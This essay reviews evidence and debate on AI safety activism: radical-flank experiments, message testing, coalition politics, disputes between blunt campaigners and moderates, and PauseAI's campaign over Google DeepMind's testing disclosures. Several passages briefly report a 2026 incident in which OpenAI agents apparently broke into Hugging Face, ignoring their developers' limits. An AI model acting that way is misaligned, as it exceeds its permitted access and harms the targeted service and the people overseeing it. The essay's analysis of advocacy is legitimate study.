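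Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9% between the surveys. The COP27 climate summit was taking place at the same time, so this rise alone is weak evidence that the protest had an effect. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew most also tended to increase their support for Friends of the Earth most (p = 0.007), which is better evidence, but the link is weak. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, and each extra point was associated with 0.09 points more support. Greater awareness therefore accounts for about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in average support, or roughly a third.

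Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with more support for climate policies, and there was a weak trend towards less support. *Protest movements*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that people in surveys of this kind may give the answers they think the researchers want. Brent Simpson co-wrote both the study reporting the experiments and the journal article on Just Stop Oil, so the two results are not fully independent.

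Other experiments have had mixed results on whether a radical flank helps moderates. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave people fake newspaper articles about protests. A radical flank raised support for the moderates in their experiment on a British university's catering (485 people). In their experiment on American fracking (455 people), it lowered support for the radicals instead. A preprint, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, reports no gain for a moderate group and a loss of support for policies such as a carbon tax.

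Researchers agree more that radical tactics make the radicals themselves unpopular. In six earlier experiments, Willer, Feinberg and a third colleague found that extreme protest makes people identify less with a cause, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two further studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which disruption alienated people from the activists but not from the climate movement. A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarised in Climate Matters' *How (radical) protest affects publics*, found that radicals can help or harm moderates, and that harm is more likely when the radicals turn to violence.

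These findings may not carry over to AI. Over 92% of Britons in the Just Stop Oil survey said they had heard of the group, and about half already supported Friends of the Earth. Probably very few people could name a moderate AI safety organisation, and radicals can't make moderates look good to people who have never heard of them. Many moderates also work for the companies that campaigners protest against, so the public may not see moderates and campaigners as one movement. Climate and meat-eating are also familiar subjects, whereas a protest could be the first thing somebody hears about AI safety.

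Radicals might also help by getting people to talk about a subject at all. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab gave Transformer the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked the protests and the group said it had failed, but Social Change Lab says that it made home insulation a much more prominent issue and that more moderate groups used that attention to win policy changes. It is hard to tell how much of this would have happened without the roadblocks.

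### Do extinction warnings crowd out present harms?

Many AI ethics researchers object that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI already harms. Gebru and her co-authors made this objection to the 2023 pause letter. Before that year's Bletchley Park summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, complained in an open letter that the government had left out the workers and communities most affected by AI. A commentator in The Wire Science asked why "Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and answered in part that warning about a hypothetical threat demands far less sacrifice from AI companies than dealing with the harm their products already do.

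In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, some people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Overall, participants were more concerned about these harms than about extinction. As *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out, Hoes called extinction fears "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results, so she seems unlikely to have been biased in favour of the people who voice them.

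This is good causal evidence that reading about extinction doesn't distract readers from other harms. It is much weaker evidence about editors, ministers and funders, who have limited front pages, working hours and grants. A minister who spends a week preparing for a summit on loss of control has a week less for software that wrongly accuses benefit claimants of fraud. Hoes was suitably cautious in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. AI ethicists could accept her results and still object to how governments use their time.

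Critics also say that warnings of extinction advertise AI companies' products. A chief executive who says his company's software could end the world is also saying that it is extraordinarily powerful, and investors may hear only the second part. Executives do have this incentive, but it is a much less plausible explanation for warnings from halt campaigners, who want the product stopped, or from Coxon, who left before his Anthropic shares vested. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also back Leading the Future, which opposes candidates who don't share its "pro-AI agenda". That would be odd if warnings were simply good for business, although a company could well want investors to hear about the danger and legislators to ignore it. Nobody seems to have measured whether such warnings attract investment, and a speaker's motive wouldn't settle whether the warning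 was true.

### Which messages get people to act

A warning can worry people without making them act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction is a poor subject for a mass campaign because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and have experienced nothing like an AI takeover. A parent can much more easily imagine a chatbot harming a lonely teenager.

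Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to compare 18 messages on six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, while those about extinction came last overall. Even among 18–24-year-olds, extinction ranked only fourth of the six themes.

Participants had to pick one message in every four as the least compelling, even if all 18 would have persuaded them to sign a petition. Every participant saw messages, so the survey can't show whether the extinction messages worked better than no message. With only three messages per theme, one bad message could also lower a whole theme's score. This happened to mental health, which scored poorly mainly because of the line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". Two of the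 authors work for the Seismic Foundation, and the paper argues for mobilising the public around everyday concerns, so the result was convenient for them.

A randomised trial by Social Change Lab in March 2026 provides better evidence. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur new to AI safety, reports that the researchers randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. Because the top score is 100, the index is probably relative, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. The trial also measured behaviour, and more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end.

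The AI issues that frighten people may not be the ones that lead them to act. Transformer also reports Social Change Lab's finding that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared a great deal about losing work to AI but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

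Neither the survey nor the trial covers the second half of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Coxon resigned. The surge in PauseAI's volunteers after his warning suggests that the risk of extinction can mobilise some people. But a few hundred unusually motivated people could easily respond to a message that leaves most of the country unmoved. A warning from someone who had just quit a job at Anthropic may also be more convincing than the same words in a survey.

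In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to separate focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to register their reactions as they listened. According to the firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), all four groups liked a case for safety rules that began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved on to the Hugging Face attack and finally to future catastrophes. This suggests that campaigners can mention catastrophe without losing either side if they don't start with it. But dial tests record what people like hearing, not whether they changed their minds or would vote differently.

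Polls find wide support for regulation but less clear support for a halt. In a Gallup poll of October 2025, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US says that pausing AGI is broadly popular. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, based on a YouGov survey of 2,911 British adults, interprets public opinion differently, saying that the country isn't asking anyone to stop. Someone who wants strict rules even if they slow progress could reasonably be counted as supporting a pause or not, depending on the wording of the question.

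Few people think of AI as a leading threat until someone asks about it. Rethink Priorities' *British public perception of existential risks* (2024) found that 9% of British adults named AI when asked for the three most likely causes of human extinction, while 58% named climate change. Later reports conflict on whether concern has fallen. The essay on extinction messages cites the Seismic Foundation as finding that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for that foundation, cite the same research as finding that concern has held steady at about 60%. Neither trend would show what campaigners achieved, because ChatGPT, the news and people's experience at work were also changing opinions.

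### Allies who want different things

Unlike halt campaigners, opponents of data centres have stopped AI companies from building things. The essay on extinction messages counts more than 800 local groups in 49 American states, and says they stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed a further $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. In one Pennsylvania town, a petition with just over 1,800 signatures ended a project. The essay contrasts this with the 300 or so people who joined PauseAI's London march in February. The difference in results is hard to dismiss, although the numbers aren't directly comparable because signing a petition is much easier than marching.

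Halt campaigners have an interest in allying with residents who oppose data centres, since fewer data centres would mean less computing power for training AI. The benefit may be limited, though, because a developer who loses a planning dispute in one county can try another, and delays to new buildings don't restrict how companies use the chips they already have. Residents object to their water and electricity bills, the noise and the loss of countryside, so a company could satisfy many of them by building elsewhere or paying for its own power station, without slowing down AI.

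The February march had the same problem. Maxime Fournes of PauseAI told the crowd that people with many different concerns had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down". But Transformer spoke to a group of picture-book authors and illustrators, one of whom had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". A musician wanted the authorities to license only legitimate uses of AI. One speaker, an academic who had won a lawsuit against Apple, talked about the power of technology companies and hardly mentioned AI.

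A pause on frontier development would do little for illustrators, because today's image generators would keep running. They would benefit more from a law that made companies pay for the art they train on, but such a law would do little to prevent an AI takeover. Unions present a similar difficulty. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, and returned to work after winning contractual limits on how studios could use it, which didn't require anyone to stop building more capable models.

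Some critics think a broad alliance would damage the case for AI safety. The policy writer Anton Leicht argued in September 2025 that others would capture such a movement and that it would confuse policy debates with misguided or unworkable proposals. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, fears that passionate people with a poor understanding of the technology would overwhelm the safety campaigners. His example is data centres' water use, on which the two sides already disagree. A campaigner who thought the complaints about water were exaggerated would have to repeat them, stay silent or offend an ally.

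Rogers thinks many technical and policy people underestimate the public's ability to understand complicated subjects. In her view, the climate movement could hold together people with very different priorities because they agreed on one overall goal, to slow and reverse the heating of the planet. She isn't sure people who worry about AI could agree on a single goal. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), her organisation described protests over AI as "disparate and localized", each concerned with a specific harm. A shared demand to slow AI development may be vague enough for all these groups to accept, but it would put off people who, like Robin Sloan, will march only for something precise.

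Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that AI safety may not get what it wants without a broader base of supporters. Those who share this view hope that people who join because of an immediate harm will come to care about larger ones. The essay on extinction messages cites Molly Russell, a British teenager whose death a coroner partly attributed to harmful online content. The Online Safety Act that followed covers far more than the kind of content she saw, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. Similar anger about chatbots and children might lead to laws on AI.

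The example shows that a law can extend beyond the harm that prompted it, but not that it will extend to what campaigners want. The Act regulates what online services show their users. A law on chatbots modelled on it might set age limits and require companies to remove illegal images without restricting the training of more capable systems. There is also no good evidence on whether people who join a march about art or water later support a halt. Organisers could gather some by surveying the same marchers twice, a year apart.

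### Backlash and the "doomer" label

Some people who share PauseAI's fears think it harms the cause simply by looking like activism. They accept that its members don't vandalise paintings or block roads, but say that its slogans and protests remind people of groups that do, and that the public expects activists to care more about their cause than about the truth. They conclude that funding PauseAI makes people less willing to trust arguments about AI risk.

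Evidence from other movements suggests this fear is exaggerated. The moderate groups in Simpson and colleagues' experiments also held demonstrations, and those of the animal rights group included singing and chanting. Yet the moderate groups' average support was about 5 on the seven-point scale and 70 on the 100-point one. In the animal rights experiment, radical demands reduced support for the group making them from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice the fall that radical tactics caused. How much this should worry PauseAI depends on whether people think pausing AI is as extreme as ending all use of animals for food. The Gallup poll suggests that most Americans don't consider slowing AI development, at least, to be extreme.

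News coverage can make a group look more radical than it is. Climate Matters describes a study of German newspapers, which found that coverage of Fridays for Future, known for its school strikes, usually mentioned the group's demands. Coverage of Last Generation, whose members glued themselves to roads, was mostly about extremism and crime. Lawful AI campaigners should therefore find it easier than lawbreaking ones to get their demands reported, but they can't control how others portray them. When Stop the AI Race marched in San Francisco in March 2026 to ask for a conditional pause, some AI-generated coverage showed a pink-haired woman screaming in front of a banner that read "SAVE OUR JOBS".

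Opponents of regulation have used the "doomer" label against people who don't want a halt. In June 2023 Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that concern about AI risk had developed into a cult. In August 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said the "doomer narratives" had been wrong. Two months later he accused Anthropic, which was building frontier models as fast as its rivals, of using fear to obtain rules that would favour it. In November 2025 Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target. The act requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require anyone to stop training models.

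Campaigners reply that their opponents would use the label whatever they did. The timing largely supports them. PauseAI was at most a few months old when Andreessen wrote about a cult, although the open letter calling for a pause had already appeared. When Trump rescinded President Biden's order on AI safety in January 2025, halt campaigners' protests were still very small. Moderates had won that order by working with officials, and protesters had little to do with its loss. Companies that expect a rule to cost them money have reason enough to fight it. Leading the Future has raised about $125 million, according to the essay on extinction messages, and Anthropic has given $20 million to a group that opposes it.

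But the reply shows only that opponents don't need the campaigners, who may still make a difference. Suppose an advertisement that calls a transparency bill the work of doomers puts off 5% of voters who have never seen an AI protest and 8% of those who have. Opponents would run it either way, but the protests would be responsible for the extra three percentage points. Simpson and colleagues warn that opponents who persuade the public that radicals and moderates are one group could cancel or reverse the benefit of a radical flank. No published study has measured whether this has happened with AI. A researcher could test it by showing the advertisement to two random groups of voters, only one of which had first read about a protest.

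Backlash could also take the form of polarisation, as de Simone fears. Social Change Lab saw slight signs of this after the Just Stop Oil protests, when support for climate policy seemed to fall a little among people already unsympathetic to Friends of the Earth and rise a little among those sympathetic to it. However, Simpson and colleagues found that the radical flank effect was much the same for Republicans and Democrats. Engagious' focus groups suggest that conservatives and liberals can still respond to the same case for AI safety rules.

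Politicians may be easier to reach with extinction warnings than the public is. According to the essay on extinction messages, a three-person team at ControlAI used them to persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties to publicly support AI safety measures. The essay's author still thinks extinction is the wrong message for building public pressure. Politicians can ask questions in a private briefing, unlike people who see the message on a placard. But signing commits a politician to little, and Britain still has no law on frontier AI, so it is hard to tell whether the briefings made politicians willing to do more than sign.

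Simpson and colleagues suggest that moderates gain most by stressing how their tactics differ from the radicals'. That advice is hard to follow in AI, because PauseAI and ControlAI lobby politicians lawfully, much as moderates do. They differ from moderates mainly in what they ask for and how bluntly they describe the danger.

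## The dispute among safety researchers over bluntness and moderation

Researchers who fear an AI catastrophe disagree about how openly to say so. Some campaigners believe moderates hide their real views to protect their influence, while some moderates believe campaigners grow careless with the facts because they spend so much time addressing people who know little about AI. The two sides have argued about this since 2023, mostly on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, the rationalists' main website.

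### The charge of concealment

In October 2023 Leahy and Gabe, colleagues at the start-up Conjecture, accused many people in AI safety of lying. They said people kept telling them in private that stopping progress towards AGI would be best but was infeasible. In public the same people supported weaker measures and avoided mentioning a stop, in case politicians took them less seriously. Leahy and Gabe count hiding a belief as lying if it predictably misleads others, whatever the motive.

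Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, a developer's promise to adopt particular safeguards once its models reach particular capability levels. They argued that researchers who praised these policies led politicians to think that specialists saw an acceptable way to keep developing AI. They also complained that Amodei had used the policies to make a moratorium look like the most extreme version of an extreme position.

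The charge holds only if many researchers want a stop, their silence misleads people, and the harm outweighs whatever their influence achieves. Leahy and Gabe's evidence that researchers want a stop came from private conversations, which nobody else can check. One commenter asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy or on company safety teams wanted one, and feared that honest disagreement would be mistaken for dishonesty. Leahy and Gabe singled out Christiano for "the loudest silence". But on the same day he published an essay saying that a long, well-enforced global pause would reduce the risk considerably if the world were united behind it. He also defended scaling policies as something companies could adopt now.

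Another commenter denied that backing a second-best policy is deceptive. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing. This is a good defence of people who state their preference when asked, but it doesn't cover a researcher who tells a minister that a scaling policy is a sensible step, knows the minister will take this to mean "sufficient", and doesn't correct the misunderstanding.

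The clearest example of evasion in the discussion came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at a Senate hearing in May 2023. A senator asked about his earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and Altman talked about jobs. When another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman hadn't named his worst fear, Altman said it was causing "significant harm to the world". Two weeks later he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction.

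Leahy and Gabe hoped safety teams would announce that the risk of everyone dying was above 10% and that a sane world would stop AI development. In September 2026 Hubinger publicly put the risk above 10% but did not call for a halt. Some of the silence Leahy and Gabe resented in 2023 may therefore have come from disagreement about a halt, since a researcher can expect disaster and still think some developers would evade a pause.

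### Soares's case for plain warnings

Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, argued that plain warnings are also more persuasive. He uses "courage" to mean naming what you think the real problem is, which you can do politely. Someone who mainly fears superintelligence shows courage by telling a senator that it could kill everyone, while offering to work together on smaller matters in the meantime, but lacks it if they talk to officials about terrorists and bioweapons instead.

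He describes a dinner in late 2024 at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest thing anyone said was that future AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that he was worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

In the discussion below the essay, Soares argued that the topics people raise in place of extinction are often no more palatable, and that they use up the little time an official has. He said they also make listeners suspicious, because someone who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for annual paperwork. He added that people who mention extinction with embarrassment learn little about how listeners would respond to a confident warning.

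Soares's best evidence was the response to advance copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book privately would not yet do so in public. Endorsing a book doesn't commit anyone to a policy, and no one sent the same readers a softer book for comparison. The response shows that a blunt warning doesn't necessarily repel respectable people, but it doesn't show that such a warning changes votes.

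Soares and his opponents draw opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares says it required little more than annual safety reports. A friend of his who helped draft it thought a slightly weaker bill might have become law. Soares thought the drafters should have said openly that AI threatened extinction, because politicians such as Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance talked about regulation as if AI were an ordinary young industry.

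Shlegeris replied that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and that he could not see who would have switched to supporting it. AI companies and investors had lobbied against even the weak version. Soares recalled telling the bill's authors at the time that his approach would make it less likely to pass but improve the public debate, though he said hindsight might have altered his memory. The two mostly agreed about the bill's chances but disagreed about whether a failed bill that named the danger would have been worth more than a mild one that nearly passed.

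Shlegeris also thought that officials had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares answered that congressional staff were already receptive in summer 2023, and that people who spoke bluntly had helped make officials receptive. Even the friend who found the endorsements surprising noted that courage might not have worked in 2023 just because it worked in 2025.

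Someone who had worked at PauseAI's global organisation gave a different kind of evidence for bluntness. He had expected people who joined over other issues to come to worry about extinction later, as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. But when the organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, nobody took it up, and media campaigns about copyright attracted little attention. He concluded that extinction should be central to everything PauseAI does. His conclusion seems to conflict with the surveys in which extinction was the least effective message, but a small group needs a few committed volunteers, and a message that most people dislike can still be the best way to find them.

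An organisation that briefs politicians could test Soares's claim fairly cheaply. It could randomly assign legislative offices to hear either about loss of control or only about bioweapons, then count how many in each group ask for a second meeting or support a bill.

### Elmore's criticism of insiders

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US is more concerned with where researchers work than with what they say. She argues that people who join frontier developers to reform the companies from within underestimate how quickly the job will change them. They want to keep their colleagues' respect, and together they find sophisticated reasons to continue. Safety researchers are especially vulnerable, in her view, because they trained for technical work and their community admires it most. She thinks this also makes them too quick to dismiss a pause, since they could lose their standing with the industry by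 supporting one.

Jobs do affect opinions. A former Google employee wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he became much more positive about advertising after joining the company and slowly became cynical again after leaving. But Elmore's account fits insiders' actions better than their beliefs. Hubinger and Marks publicly agreed with Coxon that the danger was real, and Marks said that senior staff at Anthropic worry more than junior ones. If working there has distorted their judgement, it has probably made them overestimate the good they do by staying.

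One person who disagreed with Elmore thought reasonable people were divided simply because nobody knows how the public will respond to a pause movement or how much useful safety work people can do inside companies. He asked her for a record of PauseAI's successes and downsides. That is a fair request, but people inside companies should meet it too, and their successes are at least as hard to verify.

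### Shlegeris's case for working as a moderate

Shlegeris (2025), in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, argued that moderates have better reasons than campaigners to think clearly. He wrote the essay in about 20 minutes and said he had no settled opinion on the question. By moderates he mostly means people like himself, who look for cheap safety measures that AI companies could adopt and try to persuade them to spend a little more on safety. He works outside the companies and thinks working inside them poses substantial risks to a person's judgement.

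Moderates mostly address company staff, who understand AI and know what is happening where they work, so they notice when a moderate is bluffing. If they reject an argument, they can tell him which step failed, and he can find better evidence or change his mind. Campaigners address politicians and the public, who have little time and know less about AI, so campaigners have to consider what will attract attention. They may also need allies whose reasons they don't share. Shlegeris finds many campaigners sloppy and too ready to repeat slogans, but he is enthusiastic about several radical projects and says the moderates' advantages don't prove that they have the right strategy.

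Yudkowsky replied that moderates choose beliefs that sound reasonable to one another. His main example was a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated when transformative AI would arrive by comparing AI's computing needs with those of biological brains. Her median was about 2050, which he now considers absurd. Others answered that she had put about a 25% chance on 2040 or earlier, while Yudkowsky's own writing from 2021 implied about 50%. A commenter made the more basic point that moderate strategies don't require moderate beliefs, since a researcher could expect AGI within three years and still think it best to negotiate with companies.

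Another critic compared Shlegeris to a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. Physicists also have expert audiences and quick feedback, the critic argued, but that is no reason to do physics instead of preventing a catastrophe. Asking which cheap measure a company would adopt is easier than asking how governments could stop the race. This objection doesn't refute Shlegeris's claim about habits of mind, but careful thinking about cheap measures won't help much if those measures can't prevent a takeover.

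### Ngo's two futures, and supporters of a pause who avoid PauseAI

Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, described a related worry during the 2023 debate on pausing AI. He imagined two ways the safety community could develop. In one, it becomes the place where the best young researchers go to understand new models, and supplies competent officials when the public demands regulation. In the other, it resembles the environmental movement. It reaches more people but drives away experts, exaggerates the dangers of existing models to win support, and blocks useful research, as some environmentalists block nuclear power.

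Ngo admitted that he was exaggerating but gave some real examples. Someone had called a friend of his, a machine-learning researcher, "worse than Hitler". Other people hesitated to pay for ChatGPT because they felt it made them complicit. He also quoted someone who warned that research into models' internal workings might help companies advertise products as safe. Ngo feared that this reasoning would lead activists to oppose the most productive safety work.

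Critics pointed out that anyone could write the opposite caricature, in which brilliant researchers make too little progress and attract more talent into building AI, while a broad movement wins laws and international cooperation. One saw no reason why activists couldn't accept a movement's true claims and reject its false ones. Ngo answered that culture affects which claims people notice and how they treat those who disagree. Some of what he feared has happened, since protesters in September 2026 urged all employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to quit. But the organisers of Stop the AI Race also say they want researchers to move from capabilities to safety work, which is not opposition to safety research.

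On LessWrong, a student asked why people who want to slow AI don't support PauseAI. Several said its proposals would have restricted models so weak that an amateur could train one. Others thought its list of AI risks included every available complaint, which could make careful readers trust it less. Some expected a pause to move AI development into secret military programmes. Others thought a pause was politically hopeless, and that asking for one would get them "thrown out of the room". One supporter of PauseAI admitted that backing it made him feel silly because protests seem low-status.

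Defenders replied that PauseAI's website was probably out of date and that pausing too early was better than pausing too late. Another participant saw little downside in saying that a pause would be the best policy, even if it wasn't yet achievable. He argued that researchers who call the idea useless even in theory make smaller measures look extreme too. This is a strong reply to people who keep quiet only because they think a pause won't happen, but it doesn't address the concern that a pause would make things worse.

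### Who checks the claims

Shlegeris is probably right that informed listeners catch mistakes, but they catch only the kinds they know about. An engineer at Google DeepMind can tell him that a monitoring scheme would make a product too slow, but has no special knowledge of whether the United States and China could agree on a treaty. A commenter warned that moderates will gradually accept whatever constraints company staff accept, because the feedback they receive reflects how those staff interpret reality. When someone raised a similar point about friendliness, another participant replied that moderates deal mainly with companies' safety researchers, who are generally not the ones doing harm.

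Supporters have little reason to object when a campaigner exaggerates in their favour, but campaigners also have hostile readers, such as companies' press officers and sceptical experts. Moderates can also be careless in what they say about campaigners. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that PauseAI's protesters called Altman and Amodei evil. When asked for evidence, he found a video of protesters chanting that Hassabis and Amodei were "reckless", and conceded that he might have misremembered.

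Pay and access can also keep insiders quiet without changing what they believe. An employee with unvested shares could lose a lot of money by making a public accusation, and an outside adviser may lose a meeting. Shlegeris accepts that moderates are less free to criticise companies in public. He says he makes his harsher points privately, sometimes to large groups, and that people can say more in public than they think they can. But people outside the room cannot scrutinise private remarks, which weakens the main advantage he claims for his way of working.

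### What access is worth

Advice to a company is useful only while someone there listens. One commenter suggested that the real difference between moderates and campaigners might be whether they make sure they are invited back. A machine-learning researcher who gave up his career to volunteer for PauseAI agreed that he had lost something. He still wanted to know what well-informed opponents thought but struggled to get a proper conversation with staff at frontier developers.

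However, a moderate who will never risk losing access doesn't have much leverage. Suppose an adviser learns that a company plans to skip an important safety test. If the company is sure she won't object in public, it can ignore her private objection without consequence. But the company will stop telling her its plans if she objects publicly every month. Access is most useful to an adviser who keeps most disagreements private but has made clear in advance which ones she would make public.

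Campaigners face a similar choice in how they criticise people. Responding to Soares, one writer argued that campaigners should publicly shame everyone who works towards AGI as evil, including company safety staff, and offer redemption only to those who later exposed their employers. Others answered that many people do terrible things without being evil overall, and that calling them evil ends the conversations that might change their minds. Such attacks could also discourage the whistle-blowing he wanted, since employees are unlikely to take secrets to people who have spent months denouncing them.

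### When a warning's date passes

Suppose a minister thinks a campaign group is equally likely to be a good or a bad judge of risk. When warnings name a date, those from good judges come true 60% of the time and those from bad judges 20%. The minister should then raise the chance that the group is a good judge from 50% to 75% if its warning comes true, and lower it to 33% if it doesn't.

A group that says only that there is a 10% chance of disaster within a year should lose far less credibility. If bad judges say 10% when the real chance is 1%, a quiet year should reduce the minister's confidence from 50% to only about 48%. But people forget the percentage. Christiano put the risk of irreversible loss of control at 4% for the year from September 2026. If autumn 2027 arrives without a disaster, that will be the outcome he thought most likely, but some people will remember his estimate as a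 failed prediction.

People can also mistake a proposed precaution for a failed prediction. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted developers to stop at GPT-4, and companies have since trained far more powerful systems without killing everyone. The signatories never said that GPT-5 would kill everyone, but opponents can easily make it sound as if they had. A warning also looks false when it leads people to prevent the harm. Programmers spent years fixing the millennium bug, and when little went wrong, many people concluded that it had never been a problem.

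A correct warning favors one group over its rivals mainly when the rivals predicted something else. The attack on Hugging Face supported the fear that capable agents would ignore their developers' limits, but campaigners and moderates had both warned of this, so it gives little reason to prefer either group. Yudkowsky's record is mixed. Progress since 2020 has been closer to his expectations than to Cotra's median. But other LessWrong users point out that he also expected AI to go from nearly useless at intellectual work to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months, and AI systems have been doing useful intellectual work for several years.

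Mild warnings can also backfire. Soares worries that an official whom an adviser has warned only about bioweapons will be exasperated when the adviser returns a year later to say that everyone is about to die. The official might reasonably ask why the adviser hadn't mentioned it before.

### The campaign over Google DeepMind's testing

In 2025 campaigners, journalists and a policy expert criticised how Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most advanced model. Google and other developers had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul the year before. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), the signatories had promised to report their models' capabilities and risks publicly, and to disclose whether outside organisations such as government institutes had helped test them.

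| Date in 2025 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 25 March | Google releases the model without a safety report |
| 9 April | Fortune reports the omission; Google does not say whether British or American government institutes tested the model |
| 16 April | Google publishes a six-page report that does not mention outside testing |
| 28 April | Google adds a 17-page document that mentions outside testers but does not name them |
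| End of June | PauseAI protests outside Google DeepMind's London office |
| 29 August | The press reports an open letter from 60 British lawmakers, organised by PauseAI; Google names three of its testers |

PauseAI can't take credit for the safety report, because Google published it two months before the protest. Press coverage is a more plausible cause. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) appeared a week before the report and quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy organisation, on the promises Google had made to governments. But Google may already have planned to publish the report then.

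PauseAI has a stronger claim to credit for getting the testers' names disclosed. In April, Google had failed to answer the question about government testing. In August, when TIME covered the lawmakers' letter, Google replied that it had used outside experts, including the firms Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that it had shared the model with Britain's AI Security Institute, but only after release. The question was much the same both times, and the main difference was that 60 lawmakers were now asking it. PauseAI and TIME probably deserve joint credit, since the letter prompted the story and TIME's reporter got the answer.

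When Google announced Gemini 3 that November, it named the same three firms and said that the British institute had received early access. This disclosure may reflect a lasting effect of the campaign, but Google had other reasons to make it, since competitors were publishing similar details and European rules were coming into force.

Moderates were influencing Google DeepMind by other means. Shlegeris says that his work on AI control has greatly changed what companies plan to do, and cites Google DeepMind's safety plan as an example. A sceptic replied that the idea was obvious enough for the company to have adopted it anyway, but conceded that companies often skip obvious things unless an outsider does the work. Moderates also carried out some of the testing that PauseAI wanted Google to disclose, and Google might not have named the testers without public pressure.

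The campaign also provides a small test of Shlegeris's claim about sloppiness. As he would predict, PauseAI was more precise when it expected expert readers. In *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), its account of the demonstration, PauseAI wrote that experts looking for the promised report had found "No external evaluation". A reader could easily conclude that no outsider had tested the model. PauseAI was more careful in its background document for the lawmakers' letter, where it distinguished a breach of the spirit of one commitment from an explicit breach of another, and said only that Google had failed to name its testers or state whether governments were involved.

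The careful version of the charge held up well. A critic on LessWrong who had disputed it apologised for not having read everything and agreed that Google hadn't fully complied with its commitments. He still thought they mattered little, and that Meta and xAI were far worse. PauseAI's supporters answered that Google DeepMind was the only frontier developer with its headquarters in Britain, where the lawmakers had some influence. Google had earlier told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

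### When both approaches can coexist

Moderates and campaigners can divide the work if neither obstructs the other. This went fairly well in the Google case because PauseAI asked for something that a company could do without halting development and that outside testers had no reason to oppose. PauseAI still gave extinction as its main reason for caring about the promises. The volunteer who had left machine learning also said the campaigners had considered how Google DeepMind's staff would feel.

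Moderates undermine campaigners when they present a modest measure as sufficient, or call a halt extreme while privately wishing for one. A researcher could avoid this by telling a minister, "I'd prefer an international halt if we could verify it, but this testing bill would help in the meantime." Someone who thinks a halt would be harmful should say that instead. Amodei did so in November 2026 when he called pausing undesirable as well as infeasible, so campaigners who think he is wrong still have no grounds for accusing him of concealing his view on that point.

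Campaigners undermine moderates when they oppose useful safety research or make it hard for researchers and activists to talk to each other. Some campaigners defend this friction by citing the radical flank effect, and the PauseAI volunteer thought radical demands make an audience more receptive to moderate ones. The experiments on animal rights and climate groups found no clear benefit from radical demands, so campaigners should be wary of relying on the effect.

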